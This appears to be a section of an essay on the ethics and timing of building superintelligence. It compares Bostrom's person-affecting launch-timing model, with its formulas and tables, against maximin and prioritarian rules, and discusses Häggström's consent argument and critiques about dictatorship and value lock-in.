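The figures so far have counted only future people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) considers only people who already exist and asks what would be best for them. He calls this a person-affecting perspective. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

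(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The limit depends heavily on the promised lifespan. If success brought only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

World-state maximin gives the opposite answer in this simple model and rejects the launch however small the risk of failure. For eight billion people, the worst result of launching is no further years of life, while never launching gives them 320 billion years in total, because the model assumes that holding back carries no risk of catastrophe.

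Bostrom then allows for delay. Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The best time to wait, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

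or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Put another way, the launch should happen once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). At that point another year of safety work would save no more expected life than ordinary deaths would take away.

The table combines that threshold with waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at launch after waiting | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
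|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, slow safety progress justifies launching at a higher level of risk, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If safety progress is 1 per cent a year, launching immediately is the best choice even with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

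The best wait before launch also depends on other assumptions. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people discount future years at 3 per cent. It falls to 6.7 years if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 years if each extra year of life is also worth somewhat less than the one before. All of these waits are far less cautious than world-state maximin.

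Bostrom also considers when a pause would help most. Before artificial general intelligence exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their own work, so safety should improve quickly for some months and then more slowly. For many settings of his model, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach general intelligence fast and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

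### Extra weight for the worse-off

The best launch date differs from person to person. According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and more to gain. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for better odds. He concludes that a prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, should favour launching sooner than someone who gives equal weight to everyone's benefits. He argues this verbally and does not calculate how much sooner.

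The choice between building and pausing also depends on who counts as worse off. On one view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and further years add little. The young would then have the stronger claim, and an early launch could deprive them of the years the old have already had. Bostrom accepts that this view would lengthen the best delay considerably. He rejects the view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might remove.

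Prioritarian weighting is much weaker than maximin. Suppose a society has two people, a patient dying in misery and a healthy student. The patient will die soon unless a launch succeeds, and a failed launch kills both painlessly. The numbers are levels of well-being over a whole life.

| | Patient | Student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | −20 | 60 | 40 |
| Launch fails | −20 | 15 | −5 |
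| Launch succeeds | 30 | 90 | 120 |

Launching has the higher expected total value if the risk of failure is below 64 per cent. Doubling the weight of the patient's well-being raises that limit to 74 per cent, so giving extra weight to the worse-off favours launching, as Bostrom argues. But the student's loss still counts, and with a thousand students for each patient, the limit is about 40 per cent with or without the doubling.

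Ex post maximin, which takes the expected value of the lowest level, favours launching at any risk below 100 per cent, because the patient can only gain and the student's loss never makes the student the worst-off person. The ranking would be the same if a thousand students stood to lose. Strict double maximin ranks the options equal, since the lowest possible level is −20 either way. World-state maximin rejects the launch, because the worst state has a value of −5 with the launch and 40 without it.

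These results count only people who already exist. Suppose waiting leads to M, while a successful launch leads to F, where a million future people are at −90. Ex post maximin then favours waiting. The lowest level is −20 if the launch fails and −90 if it succeeds, so a better chance of success makes launching worse by this measure. Concern for the worst-off person therefore supports a launch if we count only the patient and the student, but opposes it if we also count future victims.

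Bostrom leaves possible future generations for later work and sets aside the moral status of digital minds. He acknowledges that other perspectives could give different results. In a 2003 paper that counted future people, he found that even a very long delay could in theory be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster.

### Objections to Bostrom's assumptions

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that a model of people's lifespan and quality of life omits much of what they want. They may also want their children to live happily, the world to continue, or a society they can understand. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Kulveit replied that the analysis leaves out the patient's preferences.

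Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, only as one part of a more plausible view. He added that the patient decides about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He also pointed out that the paper discusses concern for relatives. Old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want more speed for their grandparents' sake, so the effects roughly cancel.

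Oliver Habryka argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a remote chance of immortality. He added that people and governments care about what happens after their deaths, as policies on nuclear waste and the climate show. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. Both observations are true, but the person-affecting model gives future people no weight at all, which is very different from giving them less.

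In the model, a chance that everyone dies is also equivalent to the certain death of the same share of humanity. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for either. A 97 per cent chance of losing all eight billion people is therefore as bad as losing 97 per cent of them for certain, provided that the survivors get the same long lives. World-state maximin ranks the certain loss higher, because 240 million people survive it. Strict double maximin ranks the two equal if the people killed fare equally badly in both. Anyone who cares at all about later generations has a reason to accept world-state maximin's ranking here.

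Another weakness is the assumption that people have only 40 years left without superintelligence, since narrower medical AI or ordinary research might slow ageing. Bostrom treats this as a variation on his model and does not estimate its probability, but he accepts that it could matter a great deal. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI might be no worse for them than waiting less than ten years is now.

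### Risking everyone without their consent

People who count only the living need not favour building AI quickly. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger, two family members and the driver. No sensible person would agree. Häggström argues that AI companies have an even stronger duty to hold back, because they put eight billion people at risk, don't know the odds and haven't asked permission.

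The taxi case suits maximin because the possible gain is trivial and the possible loss is enormous. Häggström and Bostrom differ mainly on whether AI resembles this case. Häggström thinks the possible harm from releasing a model far outweighs the intended good. If Bostrom's 1,400 years of healthy life are a realistic prospect, the good is not trivial for anyone alive.

Häggström does not rely on maximin. He would accept a fatal risk of 10⁻³⁰, because people take larger ones whenever they cross the street. He suspects that crossing a street also has a tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, just as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. World-state maximin treats that chance the same as a serious one.

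For larger risks, Häggström considers expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a high toll for one product. He hesitates to ban the product on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses leads to well-known paradoxes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström gives no figure, but says his is far below the present risk, which he puts at a double-digit percentage.

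He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. A limit on risk therefore has to cover the whole course of development. Neither maximin rule can account for this, since the growing chance of disaster doesn't affect how either one ranks outcomes.

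Häggström's demand for consent is separate from his view of acceptable risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. Giving every person a veto would stop almost any large project, so he asks instead for democratic consent, with at least a solid majority of the world's population agreeing before anyone builds superintelligence.

He also doubts that people share the preferences in the model. He thinks most would laugh at the idea of accepting even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess about public opinion, but an analysis of what would lengthen people's lives still doesn't give anyone the authority to gamble with them.

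A majority can't consent for everyone, however. The million people at −90 in F do not exist yet and have no vote, and a minority of living people might refuse. Individual maximin protects the worst-off person whatever the majority wants, but Häggström's condition only protects people's right to a say, so a majority could knowingly vote to build even if F were the expected result.

### Arguments for and against a pause that look beyond extinction

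In Bostrom's timing model, failure means death. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that AI could do worse than kill everyone. If the powerful made AI obey them alone, the rest of humanity might live in servitude with no hope of escape. The commenter considers this a typical result of almost solving the problem of controlling AI, and thinks the danger is growing.

This argument treats dictatorship as a result of building AI rather than of pausing. If D is possible either way, and building can otherwise lead only to F or E, world-state maximin ranks building and pausing equally, at −100 billion. If servitude under advanced AI would be worse than D, the rule favors pausing. However, the commenter's argument depends on how likely such a future is, so it uses neither maximin rule.

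Bostrom gives reasons to think that a pause could also lead to dictatorship. Enforcing a pause would require a strong apparatus of control, which could push the future toward totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military and make a coup easier. A tightly enforced worldwide ban might become permanent, because no country would be left to continue development.

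These dangers depend on the kind of pause. A company with a lead over its rivals could pause for extra safety work without new government powers, and its pause would end when a competitor caught up. Bostrom thinks this carries less risk of the harms he lists, though he notes that current leads last only a few months. D is therefore more clearly a possible result of some pauses than of others. Bostrom does not rank the options by their worst results, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

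Another commenter on the paper gives priority to preventing suffering. They agree that civilisation is in poor shape and may not cope without AI, but conclude that this makes launching less attractive. They also suspect that a totalitarian regime without superintelligence would eventually collapse and that humanity would rebuild after a catastrophe, though they are not confident of either. If they are right, a dictatorship that follows a pause would be temporary, and the future's total value could still be positive. World-state maximin would then favour pausing over any act that might end in extinction. The commenter, however, judges outcomes by the amount of suffering, not by the total value of the worst world-state or the level of the worst-off person.

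*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses expected value to argue for looking beyond extinction. It criticises Maxipok, a principle from Bostrom's earlier work that says to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a totalitarian regime that never ends. Where E and D are the possible disasters, Maxipok therefore ranks acts by their probability of avoiding both. World-state maximin ranks D below E and does not use the probability of either.

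The paper's main example is a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from engineered diseases this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5 per cent. If a future without the government is worth 100 when extinction is avoided, the 1 per cent risk reduces its expected value to 99, compared with 95 under the government. Maximising expected value therefore favours not creating the government, while Maxipok favours creating it. World-state maximin also favours creating it, because the worst result is 95 with the government and 0 without it. Strict double maximin cannot rank the two options without details of how the worst-off person would fare under each.

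*Beyond Existential Risk* also suggests that international agreements could delay artificial general intelligence and give humanity more time to deliberate. The worry is that the technology's arrival could fix values, institutions and the distribution of power for a very long time, even if nobody dies. Both maximin rules can give no weight to this reason for a pause, because an arrangement that makes most of the future somewhat worse changes their rankings only if it also affects the worst possible total or the worst-off possible person.
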